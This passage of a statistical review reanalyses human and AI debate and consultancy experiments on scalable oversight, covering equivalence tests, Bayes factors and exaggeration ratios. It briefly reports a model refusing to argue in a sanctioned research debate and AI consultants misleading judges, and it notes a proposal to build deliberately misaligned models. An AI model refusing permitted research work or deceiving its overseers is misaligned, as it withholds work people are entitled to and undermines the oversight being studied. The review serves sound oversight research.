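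The guidelines were also poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study therefore gives a precise estimate of the effect of these guidelines, but leaves open whether better ones would help.

The guidelines significantly reduced accuracy in the first wave of recruitment (67 participants, p = 0.027) but made no significant difference in the second (39 participants, p = 0.54). Before the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which may have removed the harm. But the estimated effects differ by about 4 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than that, so the data don't establish that the effect differed between the waves.

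The group of ten without AI help averaged 73%, which the paper describes as comparable to the other groups. The difference between this group and the one that saw only GPT-4's answer is 1 point, with an interval from about −8 to +10. GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy considerably without this comparison revealing it.

### How far these nulls reach

In the AAAI version, Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They limit their conclusions to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and note that they did not study stronger methods such as multi-turn debate.

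That caution is right for both studies, but for different reasons. Study 1 tested a form of debate and was too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Study 2 was precise, but it tested guidelines instead of debate. Combining them into a general finding that help for judges doesn't work would make the null result about arguments seem as precise as the one about guidelines.

They also write that they know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which a protocol beat open consultancy. This is a useful warning that these protocols have little support in realistic conditions. How strongly it counts against them depends on how many such tests there have been and how large they were. Their own Study 1 shows how a protocol could fail to beat open consultancy simply because the sample was small.

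### A project that stopped before it could measure an effect

Researchers at New York University tried to create a larger expertise gap by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots that used models from 2023 and 2024 as debaters and consultants. Judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the one the program would produce. They could search the web.

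Each pilot had data from five judges, covering 10 debates and 10 consultancies. In the first, which used GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 debates and all 10 consultancies. The team then switched to harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in 8 debates and 9 consultancies. After that, the team dropped the project in its existing form.

The pilots produced too few judgments to estimate an effect. Combined accuracy was 80% for debate and 95% for consultancy, and a Fisher exact test, which suits samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.34. That test assumes the judgments are independent, and these were not, because each pilot used only four questions and both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were about the same program. The postmortem reports no significance test or confidence interval.

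Adding more judges would not have fixed the comparison, because judges were already 95% accurate with consultancy and debate could have improved on that by at most 5 points. Judges didn't need an opponent to expose wrong answers because the models defended them so badly. GPT-4 Turbo gave vague arguments, and one debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue when the instructions suggested misleading the judge. On harder questions, it refused less often, but the models defending right answers made more mistakes.

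The postmortem's author writes, "I don't see this as a negative result for debate", because such high accuracy in consultancy implies that the set-up was not valid. This explanation also came after the results, but it is easier to accept than most. The team used consultancy partly to check whether models could fool the judges, and that check doesn't depend on how well debate performs. They acted on it after the first pilot by choosing harder questions because consultancy accuracy was too high. The author concludes that experiments of this kind need models that can argue persuasively for wrong answers, and suggests deliberately creating misaligned models to do this.

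## The view that small positive results are no firmer than the nulls

The forum user habryka (2023) shared the paper by Michael and colleagues soon after it appeared, in *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One reader thought that a rise from 74% to 84% was too small to call promising. The reader noted that the paper came from an academic group, suspected that academics would present any result as positive, and suggested treating this one as "a de-facto negative result". After looking at the data, the reader added that the error bars looked wide for samples of this size and that only one pair of the four groups differed significantly. That difference had a p-value of 0.04 and might not remain significant after a correction for testing several pairs.

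Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that he saw the result as positive and would have said otherwise in the paper if he hadn't. The team had expected a clear difference between human debate and human consultancy, which they treated as the main comparison. They had not corrected for multiple tests, and he wished they had more data. Another reader noted that some of the same researchers had published the two null results of 2022, which is evidence against a habit of presenting every result as a success.

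### The four groups

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. The researchers kept only questions that most hurried readers had got wrong and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

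Judges gave a probability for each answer before the arguments began and again after every round. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Judges were paid by the hour, so their incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard.

| Experts | Protocol | Judgments | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
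|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, and only the human debates did better than that on average. The score is useful here because it reflects how sure judges were, whereas accuracy only records which side they chose. Human debate scored 0.35 higher than human consultancy, and the penalty for extra rounds explains less than 0.07 of that. Judges' probabilities were therefore better after debates. However, the paper gives no interval for the gap, and a few confident mistakes can change an average like this considerably.

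The difference in length is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Human debates took fewer rounds than those in any other group (p < 0.0001), as the sceptical reader acknowledged.

### How firm the 10-point gain is

The published percentages and p-value fit 130 correct judgments out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy. With these counts, the gain is 10.5 points and the standard error is 5.3, if the judgments are independent. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. (Its lower end is a hair below zero even though p = 0.04, because the test estimates the standard error slightly differently.)

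This interval doesn't support calling the result negative. A true gain of 21 points fits the data as well as a true gain of zero does, and any loss fits them worse. The reader treated weak evidence for a gain as evidence that there was none, which is the same kind of mistake as taking a null result to mean "no effect".

The evidence is weak, though. The p-value would have risen from 0.04 to 0.06 if judges had been wrong in one more debate, and to 0.07 if they had been right in one more consultancy. The main table lists 154 human debates, but an appendix lists 155. If the judge of the extra debate was wrong, the p-value for the larger sample is 0.06. The continuity correction, a common correction for small samples, also raises the original p-value to 0.06. None of these changes would move the estimated gain by much more than a point.

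Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on what the team planned. Four groups make six pairs, and multiplying the p-value by six gives 0.26. That correction is too strict if one comparison was the main one from the start. However, the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed consultancy in June, so they could not have chosen this comparison before seeing any debates. Correcting for two comparisons, one for human experts and one for GPT-4, is a reasonable compromise and gives a p-value of 0.09.

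The timing of the consultancies is another problem, because when they began, judges had months of practice with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. This could have exaggerated debate's advantage, though general practice with the stories and the software could have reduced it by helping judges in the later consultancies. The mix of participants also changed over the summer. Michael and colleagues checked for differences between judges with a statistical model, which gave p = 0.0487, but that model does not account for when they judged, so it cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the protocol.

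Two judges also account for much of the gain. The two most accurate judges, who both co-wrote the paper, were right in all 36 human debates they judged. The other judges were right in about 94 of 118, or 80%, which is only 6 points above the accuracy for all consultancies. This comparison is unfair to debate, because it removes the best judges from the debate results but not from the consultancy results. Michael said that the pair did comparatively worse in the other groups, but the paper doesn't give their scores for those groups. Using authors as judges is also a problem, because they know which protocol they expect to do better and can tell whether one expert is arguing or two.

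### Why significant results from small studies run high

With a standard error of 5.3 points, a gain has to reach about 10.4 points to be significant. If only significant results get attention, readers will see gains of at least that size even when the true gain is much smaller.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend working out how large this distortion could be, both before and after collecting data. They call overestimates of this kind Type M errors, for magnitude, and measure them with the *exaggeration ratio*:

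exaggeration ratio = average size of significant estimates / size of the true effect

A significant estimate in the wrong direction is called a Type S (sign) error. The table below applies the calculation to a study with the same standard error as the comparison of human debate and consultancy, assuming normally distributed estimates.

| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio |
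|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 12.6 points | 6.3 |
| 5 points | 16% | 13.1 points | 2.6 |
| 10 points | 47% | 14.5 points | 1.4 |
| 15 points | 81% | 16.8 points | 1.1 |

If debate truly added 2 points, a significant result from a study like this would overstate the gain about sixfold, and about one significant result in seven would show a loss. If debate added 15 points, most such studies would detect the gain, and their estimates would be nearly right.

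Selecting significant results causes the distortion, so an estimate that researchers would have published anyway is not biased in this way. Michael and colleagues would probably have published this result whatever it was, given their group's earlier nulls. The table therefore overstates the problem for their paper. It applies better to a reader of the debate literature who remembers only the significant gains.

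Another way to discount a noisy estimate is to combine it with what seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose someone was 95% sure that the true gain lay within 10 points of zero. Combining that belief with the observed gain of 10.5 points gives a best estimate of about 5 points. If they had instead been 95% sure that it lay within 20 points of zero, the best estimate would be about 8.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools because he doesn't want to summarise results by whether they are significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because Gelman's paper with Carlin firmly recommends the calculations. The journal article *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that calculating these errors does not help researchers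 design a study or interpret its results, and that they should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size.

The 2023 result also warrants caution under that alternative. The data do not establish that the gain from debate exceeded 5 points (one-sided p = 0.15), or even 2 points (p = 0.06).

### Significant with people, not significant with GPT-4

Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant when the experts were people, but not when the expert was GPT-4. This doesn't show that debate works with human debaters and fails with GPT-4, because one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another well outside it even when the true gains are the same. The intervals for the gains overlap, running from about 0 to 21 points for people and from about −15 to +10 for GPT-4.

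Testing the conclusion requires comparing the two gains directly. The gain was 10.5 points with people and −2.1 with GPT-4, so the difference is 12.6 points. Its standard error combines those of the two gains:

SE = √(5.3² + 6.4²) = 8.3 points

The interval runs from about −4 to +29 points, and the p-value is about 0.13. The study therefore does not establish that debate helped more with human experts than with GPT-4. Even if the true gains were 10.5 points with human experts and zero with GPT-4, a study of this size would have only about a 24% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that to 80% would take about five times as many judgments in every group.

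Michael and colleagues also claim in their abstract that more skilled debaters raise accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy. Judges were 6 points more accurate in human debates than in GPT-4 debates (p = 0.24), and 6 points less accurate in human consultancies than in GPT-4 consultancies (p = 0.32). The results section reports that neither difference was statistically significant, so the abstract presents as evidence a pattern that chance could easily have produced.

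A narrower claim about deception has better support. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. If consultants defended the wrong answer in half of each group's consultancies, a gap this large has a p-value of about 0.003. People were clearly better at misleading judges, which is a reason to expect consultancy to get worse as experts become more skilled. Total accuracy fell by much less because judges were also more likely to believe human consultants who defended the right answer.

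### The October 2026 study

The study by Carro and colleagues raises the same two problems, but its main result is firmer. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. For one pair, judges had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had supported exploratory research and then found such flights unviable. The first claim is correct, while the second fits the mistaken belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

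Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so the results do not depend on a few people judging repeatedly. Participants chose between two claims, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. One group chose between the same claims before and after the debate, while a second group chose afterwards between a related pair from the same topic. A third group questioned a consultant. The table's counts come from the published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts as if judges were independent.

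| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Change in points (95% interval) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same claims | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 (+7 to +26) | 0.028 |
| Debate, related claims | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | +7.9 (−4 to +20) | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 (−17 to +12) | 1.0 |

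For the first and third groups, Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and checks whether they split more unevenly than expected by chance. In the first group, 19 of the 23 who changed went from wrong to right, which would give a p-value of about 0.003 before correction. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a set by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, with a maximum of 1. The main result remained significant. The 2023 result would not remain significant after a correction for even two tests.

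The correction also explains the two p-values of 1.0, which do not mean there was no change. Without it, the p-values are about 0.14 for debate with related claims and 0.86 for consultancy. Although the corrected p-values are identical, Carro and colleagues say in their introduction that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims but that consultancy does not improve accuracy. The changes in the two groups differ by about 10 points, with an interval from −8 to +29, so the data do not show that debate about one claim helped people judge another any more than consultancy did.

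The two debate groups' results differ partly because Carro and colleagues tested them differently. They compared the first group's final accuracy with its accuracy beforehand. They compared the second group's with 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, because those judges answered about different claims before and after. If both groups are compared with 50%, neither result is significant. The p-value is about 0.18 for the first group, which judged the same claims both times, and 0.14 for the second, which judged related ones.

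This also raises a doubt about the main result. Judges in the first group began below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing again would have raised their accuracy. If that had happened, judges who started out right would have switched as often as those who started out wrong, but 35% of those who were wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who were right (p ≈ 0.01). After consultancy, 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right switched, so the consultants changed many judges' minds without moving them towards the truth.

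The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain. The improvement was 19 points larger after debate (p = 0.03 before any correction), but final accuracy was only 9 points higher, with an interval from −6 to +24. The two measures differ because the debate group started 10 points lower.

The study's title says that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not, which again compares a significant result with non-significant ones. A direct comparison supports the title's claim for some models. Claude Sonnet 4, judging without any instruction about what to believe, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the gap between that change and the human gain is far too large to explain by chance. But when the researchers instructed models to start from a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significantly.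 Those gains of 10 and 7 points lie within the interval for the human gain, so the data do not show that people benefited more than these two models. The abstract calls the model results "mixed", which is more accurate than the title.

Carro and colleagues are more careful about another result, which they say readers should treat as descriptive. People who began with a false general belief gained 24 points from debate, and those who began with a true one gained 9, but neither change was significant after correction.

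### The same debates in front of more judges

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Only an unusually large effect could pass the corrected threshold. If one of the 19 people who went from wrong to right had gone the other way, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.1. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but it makes the results that pass more exaggerated.

The paper contains the data to check this. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Their solo answers should show the same effect as the first group's.

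| Group | Judges | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 19 | 4 | +16.3 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 21 | 7 | +11.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 18 | 14 | +3.8 |
| All three | 324 | 58 | 25 | +10.2 |

The combined gain across the three groups is 10 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16. The two additional groups alone give a gain of 8 points, with an interval from 1 to 14, though neither was significant separately after correction. The three gains differ by no more than chance could explain, and together they are better evidence that debate helped than the headline result alone. Someone who only counted significant results would miss this, because they would record one success and two failures. The three gains also suggest that the headline figure overstates the improvement by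 about half.

These figures exclude participants who failed an attention check or finished very quickly. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, after also removing some at random to balance the numbers who began with true and false general beliefs. Excluding inattentive judges probably raised the measured gain, since people who skim a debate have little reason to change their answer.

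The combined data add less precision to the comparison with consultancy, because there is still only one consultancy group of 80 people. Final accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from −2 to +22. Adding consultancies would now improve that estimate much more than adding debates.

### What a repeat of the 2023 study could settle

Sample size is a good reason to doubt many of the results about debate, but not all of them equally. The positive result with human experts and the null with GPT-4 are about equally imprecise, so anyone who dismisses one for its sample size should be wary of the other. The single-turn null from 2022 is more precise, with a margin of error of about 4 points even under pessimistic assumptions, compared with more than 10 for the 2023 gain.

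A repeat of the 2023 study at the same size would settle little. If the true gain were 10.5 points, the repeat would find a significant difference only about half the time, and its estimate could differ from the first by up to 15 points by chance. A second study that found a loss of 3 points would be consistent with the original, even though it would look like a refutation. With four times as many judgments, the margin of error would fall to about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 10 points from no gain.

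A larger repeat could also remove some of the doubts about the original if the researchers named the main comparison in advance, ran debates and consultancies over the same months, and assigned judges to them at random. Keeping the original schedule would repeat any bias it caused, and the larger sample would make the biased estimate look more reliable.

Later experiments with AI debaters, by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, also found gains of about 10 points over consultancy. If the 2023 gain had been mostly luck, later gains would probably have been smaller, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, those experiments used different experts, judges and questions, so they are not replications.

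Repeating a study that uses questions about short stories, however many times, would not show whether its result holds for problems where the expert's advantage is more than having read the text.

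## The view that a null counts only when it rules out gains that matter

A study that is too small to detect a modest gain can still rule out a large one. An equivalence test checks whether a null result rules out every difference large enough to matter.

The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

### How an equivalence test works

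An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the true difference is zero, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an effect. Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that this also rewards imprecision when a researcher hopes to find nothing, because a noisier study is more likely to produce a null result. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and a noisy study will usually fail to reject it.

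The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Choose a *margin*, Δ, such that a difference of Δ or more would matter.
2. Test whether the data reject a gain of Δ or more.
3. Test whether the data reject a loss of Δ or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

If d is the observed accuracy gain and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are

z(gain) = (d − Δ)/SE

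z(loss) = (d + Δ)/SE

With a 5% error rate, we reject the gain if z(gain) is below −1.645 and the loss if z(loss) is above +1.645. The cut-off is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because each test is one-sided. Running two tests requires no correction because we claim equivalence only if both succeed.

A 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, gives the same result. Both tests reject if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

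The whole confidence interval must lie between the margins, not just the estimate. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of two groups whose average mood differs by 0.32 points on a rating scale, with margins of ±0.5. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to +0.35, so the groups could easily differ by more than the margin. With 200 people in each group and the same 0.32-point difference, the interval just fits inside the margins.

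A successful test shows that the difference is probably smaller than the margin, not that it is zero. The chapter therefore advises researchers to state the margin wherever they report the conclusion, including in the abstract, and to avoid wording such as "no effect" or "similar".

### Four possible outcomes

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the four possible combinations of results when a significance test and an equivalence test are run on the same data. Experiments on ways to help judges include an example of each, if the margin is set at 5 points, a value chosen here only for illustration. The intervals are calculated from published results on the assumption that judgments, or participants' average scores, are independent.

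| Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? | Example | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Research guidelines against no guidelines | −1.3 | −2.9 to +0.3 |
| Yes | No | Human debate against human consultancy, 2023 | +10.5 | +1.7 to +19.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Arguments added to snippets, single-turn study | −2.2 | −3.8 to −0.6 |
| No | No | GPT-4 debate against GPT-4 consultancy, 2023 | −2.1 | −12.6 to +8.4 |

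Only the result for the guidelines is an informative null. The GPT-4 result is also null but inconclusive, because the data rule out neither zero nor a difference large enough to matter. A reader who looked only at significance would group the two results together.

A difference can be real and still too small to matter, so the single-turn result is not contradictory. Under the pessimistic assumptions about repeated workers and questions, its 90% interval would widen to about −5.4 to +1.0, and it would fail both tests.

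The gain with human debaters is significant but might be smaller than 5 points. Fitzgerald recommends a stricter procedure, three-sided testing, which counts an effect as meaningful only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin. The human result would then be inconclusive too. This seems fair, because if a null has to exclude worthwhile gains, a positive result should have to exclude trivial ones.

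### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

Michael and colleagues did not report an equivalence test for GPT-4, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. The percentages are consistent only with 68 correct judgments in the 87 debates and 61 in the 76 consultancies. The estimated gain from debate over consultancy is therefore −2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.4 points if the judgments are independent.

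The 95% interval runs from −14.6 to +10.4 points and the 90% interval from −12.6 to +8.4. The p-value for the usual test against zero is 0.74. The next table gives the p-values for the two one-sided tests at three margins.

| Margin | Test against a gain this large | Test against a loss this large | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | p = 0.13 | p = 0.32 | No |
| 10 points | p = 0.03 | p = 0.11 | No |
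| 15 points | p = 0.004 | p = 0.02 | Yes |

The data therefore rule out a gain of 10 points but not a gain of 5. They don't establish equivalence within 10 points, because they don't rule out debate making judges 10 points less accurate. The smallest margin that would establish equivalence is about 12.6 points, which is larger than the gain that made human debate look promising.

The paper's statement "we find no difference" is therefore too broad. The data show only that debates between copies of GPT-4 probably did not raise these judges' accuracy on these questions by 10 points. It would be more precise to report that the difference was not significant, and that the data exclude gains above 8.4 points but are compatible with smaller gains and with losses of up to 12.6 points.

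Even the narrow claim is fragile. If judges had been right in two more debates, the p-value against a gain of 10 points would have been 0.06. It would also exceed 0.05 if reusing judges and stories increased the variance by slightly more than a third. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story and sometimes held several debates on one question, so an increase of that size is plausible.

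The data also reject a gain of 10.5 points (p = 0.02), the estimate for human debaters. This doesn't show that GPT-4 debates helped less than human ones, because the test doesn't account for the uncertainty in the human estimate.

### When only a gain matters

Suppose a company supervises its models with consultancy and is considering debate, which would cost more. It will switch only if debate improves accuracy enough to justify the cost. A gain of zero and a loss of 10 points would lead to the same decision, so the company needs only the test against a worthwhile gain. If switching would require a gain of at least 10 points, the GPT-4 data are a reason not to switch to debates like these. If 5 points would be enough, the data are inconclusive.

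Lakens applies the same reasoning to a failed replication in psychology. An earlier study had found that people exposed to organic food judged moral wrongs more harshly. The replication, with 184 people, found almost no difference, and an equivalence test rejected effects of more than 0.38 points in either direction on a seven-point scale. He notes that testing only for harsher judgments would have been enough, since that was the original prediction.

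A researcher should choose the one-sided test because of the decision at stake, and ideally before seeing the data. Otherwise, a researcher could easily switch to it after an equivalence test fails. With a margin of 10 points, the GPT-4 result fails the equivalence test but passes the one-sided test, which ignores possible losses.

Losses matter when the new protocol has another advantage. A company might prefer debate because it is quicker, or because it expects debate to hold up better as models become more persuasive. It would then want to check that accuracy would not fall much, using a *non-inferiority test*. The GPT-4 data would give little reassurance, because they don't exclude a loss of 12 points. Losses also matter to anyone who claims that a protocol makes no difference, or who suspects, as the two-turn study suggested, that arguments mislead judges.

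The two margins don't have to be equal. Fitzgerald gives the example of an expensive intervention that competes with several others for funding. Even a small loss counts against it, because the money could have paid for something that worked. The margin for losses should therefore be narrower than the margin for gains.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If a company replaced its protocol three times, each time accepting one up to 5 points worse, it could lose 15 points without failing a test. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, cite work suggesting that it is not a major problem on average in clinical trials, but they take it as a further reason to choose margins carefully. Comparing each new protocol with the original as well as its predecessor would reveal the accumulated loss.

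### Bayesian alternatives

A p-value of 0.13 against a gain of 5 points means that if the true gain were 5 points, a result this low or lower would occur 13% of the time. It does not mean that such a gain has a 13% probability. Someone deciding whether to use debate would probably rather know the probability that it helps.

Bayesian methods can provide this, but they need a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible gain was before the study. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each gain is afterwards. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then

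posterior mean = (m/s² + d/SE²) / (1/s² + 1/SE²)

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(1/s² + 1/SE²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed gain, weighted toward the more precise of the two.

Suppose someone expected no gain on average from GPT-4 debates and was 95% sure that the true difference lay within about 20 points of zero, so m = 0 and s = 10. After the GPT-4 result, the posterior has a mean of −1.5 points and a standard deviation of 5.4. The probability of a gain above 10 points falls from 16% to 2%, and that of a gain above 5 points falls from 31% to 11%.

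These figures lead to much the same conclusion as the one-sided tests. With a completely flat prior, which treats every possible difference as equally plausible, the posterior probabilities of gains above 10 and 5 points are 3% and 13%, exactly the same as the p-values.

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a close Bayesian counterpart to TOST. His rule is to accept equivalence if the 95% most credible values all lie within the margins, a range he calls the *region of practical equivalence*. For the person in the example, these values run from −12.0 to +9.0 points, so the rule gives no decision with a margin of 10. TOST also fails at that margin. But under the same posterior, there is a 93% probability that the difference is less than 10 points in either direction. Someone willing to act on 90% certainty could therefore accept equivalence even though neither formal rule is met.

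### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data if the gain is exactly zero) / P(data if the alternative is true)

The alternative hypothesis has to specify which gains to expect. A reader impressed by the human debates might have expected a gain of about 10 points from GPT-4, with a standard deviation of 5. The GPT-4 result is 3.7 times as probable if debate added nothing as it is under this alternative (a Bayes factor of 3.7). A reader who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of no gain at 79%.

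The Bayes factor, like the one-sided test, is evidence against a gain of around 10 points. It does not show that the true difference is small, and the reader's alternative gives little weight to losses, which the equivalence test could not exclude. The Bayes factor can therefore look more favourable to the null than the failed equivalence test without contradicting it.

Harms and Lakens demonstrate the opposite disagreement with simulated data for 664 patients with back pain. Half took a meditation class and half waited. Pain fell by 1.9 mm more in the meditation group on a 100 mm scale, which was not significant. The equivalence test firmly rejected differences of 9 mm or more, but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by only 2.95 to 1. The alternative hypothesis predicted a fairly large effect, based on trials of a different therapy, and the observed difference didn't fit either hypothesis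 especially well.

For decisions about debate, the posterior probability of a worthwhile gain is usually more helpful than a Bayes factor. Two protocols are unlikely to produce exactly the same accuracy, so the hypothesis of zero gain is hard to take literally. Choosing between them also doesn't require knowing whether the gain is zero or a tenth of a percentage point.

### The objection that the prior decides the answer

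Critics of Bayesian methods object that different priors can give different answers from the same data. The next table shows how much the choice of prior matters for the GPT-4 result. Each probability in the last column assumes that the prior in its row is correct and gives no special weight to a gain of exactly zero.

| Prior for the gain | Bayes factor in favour of zero | Probability of a gain above 5 points |
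|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 30 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 5 | 3.7 | 54% |

Widening the prior from 10 to 30 points more than doubles the Bayes factor but barely changes the probability of a worthwhile gain. The wider prior gives substantial weight to gains of 40 points, although judges were already right in about 80% of consultancies and could not have improved by more than about 20 points. It therefore predicts the data badly, and the Bayes factor favors zero more strongly as a result. Anyone could strengthen a null result this way by choosing an unrealistic alternative.

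The Bayes factor in the simulated pain study is also sensitive to the prior's standard deviation. Harms and Lakens based their alternative on a meta-analysis that estimated an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.98. They set the prior's standard deviation to 0.37, half the width of that interval. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.19, and using that instead would give a Bayes factor of about 13 rather than 3.

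The optimist in the last row of the table still thinks a gain above 5 points is slightly more likely than not. That is reasonable for someone with strong expectations who has seen only a small study, but it also means the study could not have settled a disagreement between an optimist and a sceptic. Reporting results for several priors shows this. If reasonable priors lead to different decisions, collecting more data would be more useful than arguing about which prior is right.

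TOST also requires this kind of judgment, because someone has to choose the margin. But a margin is usually easier to discuss, since people who disagree about how likely debate is to work can often agree on how large a gain would justify using it.

### The objection that researchers can choose a convenient margin

Someone who has already seen the 90% interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. With a margin of 13 points, for example, GPT-4 debate and consultancy would count as equivalent. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme version in which researchers always choose the narrowest margin that gives equivalence, so every study would demonstrate it, including studies of large effects.

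Their simulations show that the rate of false claims rises as the margin depends more closely on the data. If the margin is independent of the data, the rate stays at or below 5%, even when researchers set the margin late. Setting it late is therefore a problem only if they would have chosen a different margin after a different result.

Medical regulators have used this principle both to accept and to question claims that a drug is not meaningfully worse than another treatment. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, tried to show that it worked better than another treatment and failed. They had not set a non-inferiority margin, but the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that Afrezza was not meaningfully worse, because insulin trials had a standard margin of 0.4% on a measure of blood sugar and the confidence interval ended at 0.3%. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran met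 a margin set in advance, but the agency's advisers judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused to approve the drug partly for that reason.

Setting a margin in advance therefore doesn't make it a good one. Fitzgerald notes that a researcher who wants to find no effect can preregister a wide margin, and he recommends asking independent experts or the people affected by the decision what the margin should be. In the simulated pain study, the result depended on the margin. Harms and Lakens planned the sample around an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 4.5 mm, but tested equivalence with a margin of 9 mm. With a margin of 4.5 mm, the test would have narrowly failed at their chosen 1% error rate (p = 0.013).

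Debate research has no standard margin, and Michael and colleagues did not propose one. Any margin applied to their data now, including 5 or 10 points, is chosen after the result is known. The best protection against this is to publish the interval, so that readers can apply their own margins.

The end of an interval is not a firm limit, though. The European Union's advisers on medicines accept narrowing a margin after seeing the data but not widening it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this could encourage researchers to start with a very wide margin and shrink it to fit. They cite a warning that a claim based on the narrowest margin that works has only about a 50% chance of succeeding again. The GPT-4 data only just exclude a gain of 8.4 points. If the true difference were exactly the observed −2.1 points, a repeat of the same size would exclude that gain only half the time.

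### Power calculated after the study

Some researchers try to interpret a null by calculating the study's power afterwards, treating the observed effect as the true one. For the GPT-4 comparison, a true difference of −2.1 points would give a power of about 6%. A defender of debate could cite this as proof that the study was too small to be informative.

But this *observed power* is just the p-value in another form. Any comparison of this kind with a p-value of 0.74 has an observed power of about 6%, whatever its sample size. A very large study that estimated a difference of −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.1, would have the same p-value and observed power, even though it would exclude any gain above 0.2 points. Observed power is about 50% when the p-value is exactly 0.05 and lower when the p-value is higher, so it is low for every null result.

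It makes more sense to calculate power for a gain chosen independently of the data. If GPT-4 debates truly added 10 points, a study with this standard error would have about a 35% chance of finding a significant difference. However, this calculation ignores the observed result, a small loss, which is some evidence against a 10-point gain. This is why the one-sided test could reject that gain despite the low power.

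A nonsignificant result may not rule out an effect, even when the study had high power to detect it. Suppose a study has 80% power to detect a gain of 10 points, which requires a standard error of about 3.6, and it finds a gain of 6.5 points with a p-value of 0.07. The 90% interval runs from about +1 to +12, so it includes a gain of 10 points. Researchers used to argue that an effect was probably absent if a study had high power to detect it and found nothing significant. By that argument, a gain of 10 points would be unlikely here. Harms and Lakens say that equivalence tests have replaced this approach and that statisticians no longer recommend it.

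Power remains useful for planning a study. After the study, an interval is more informative because it reflects both the result and the precision of the data.

### How often researchers misread nulls in other fields

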